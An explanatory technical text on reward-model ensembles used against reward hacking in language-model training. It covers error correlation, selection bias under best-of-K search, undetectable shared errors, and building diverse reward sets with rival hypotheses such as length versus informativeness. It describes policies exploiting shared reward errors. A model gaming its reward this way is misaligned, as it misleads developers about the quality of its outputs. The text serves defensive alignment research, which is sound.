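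Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that averaging reward models removes their independent errors. If developers draw n reward models independently from the same training process and find the exact KL-penalised solution for their average, the resulting policy's true reward approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. The limit is the true reward of the policy optimal for the process's average reward model. This is as good as training on the true reward if that average is correct, but if it is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the one optimal for the biased reward.

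Convergence can be slow when the KL penalty is weak. In the worst case, the constant in the proof is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. With M = 5 and β = 1, this is about 22,000. The theorem therefore explains why ensembles help but does not predict how many models a developer needs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how correlation limits the benefit. If J models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth only

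J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. The table converts this into the typical size of the error in the average score, as a percentage of one model's.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 72% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

If models have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to only two independent models. In a set of five models with a correlation of 0.8, reducing the correlation to 0.5 helps more than adding any number of models correlated at 0.8.

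These errors matter more when a system searches harder for high scores. Suppose it draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average error has a standard deviation of s and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen response's true quality is, on average, at most

2s√(2 log K)

below the best of the K. Searching 10,000 responses instead of 100 raises this bound by 41%, which would cancel most of the gain from replacing one model with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

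### Why shared errors are hard to see

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the part of their errors that they don't share. If five models all score a response 3, its true quality might be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, however many responses they collect. Such a response would count as especially trustworthy under a penalty for disagreement, and it would also help a policy pass a dominance test under all five models.

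Shared errors have limited ensembles in practice since the early experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concluded that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more diverse and more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But all the members still agreed on many reward hacks, and the ensemble was as vulnerable to those as any one member.

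To measure shared errors, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its errors are indistinguishable from an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with independent errors, ideally ones that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. For each response, the developer calculates a reward model's apparent error against each measure. The covariance between the two sets of apparent errors estimates the variance of the model's real error, because the measures' own errors cancel. If both measures are language models from the same family, they may share errors, which the method would again attribute to the ensemble.

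### Building the set

Developers should start by varying the reward models' training data. Training five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds mostly protects against random variation in training. If all the annotators preferred confident answers, all five models will probably learn that preference. Training some of the models on comparisons from other annotators, or from experts with time to check facts, is more likely to produce models that score confident answers differently.

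Reward models trained on different data may still share a bias if they all start from the same pretrained base. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the values in reward models to pretraining. Developers should therefore use base models from separate pretraining runs, preferably from different organisations, though even these may have been trained on much of the same text.

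This diversity takes more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work that reduced it by giving one shared network several output layers. Another study found that ensembles of separately trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Both designs keep a common base, so they are poor substitutes for separately pretrained models when the concern is a shared bias.

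Some rewards in the set should come from explicit rival hypotheses about what people want. Suppose annotators preferred longer summaries. Perhaps they valued the extra information, or length only made the summaries look thorough. Models trained on the original comparisons may never separate these explanations, because both fit the data. A reward for the first hypothesis could count the important facts in a summary, and one for the second could subtract points for padding and unsupported claims. A policy that dominates the reference under both rewards hasn't gained its advantage through length alone.

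A rival reward is useful only if it scores some responses differently from the other rewards in the set. Developers can check this with responses that exploited a reward in earlier training runs. If every reward in the set scores such a response highly, the set needs another reward that doesn't. This check covers only known exploits, so people should also look for new ones among the responses that every reward scores highly.

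As with several thresholds, testing more rewards doesn't require a stricter significance level, because the policy must pass every test. But with more tests, a good policy is more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it had a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Tests on the same responses are usually correlated, which reduces this problem, but a long list of rewards still requires more test data.

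If no policy except the reference passes, the developer can look for the reward that blocks the best candidate. Removing that reward after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the requirement, unless the developer has a reason independent of the candidate to think the reward implausible. It is better to divide the rewards into two groups before training. The policy must dominate exactly under rewards that represent serious harm, while Müller and Wiesel's tolerance can apply to rewards where a small loss is acceptable.
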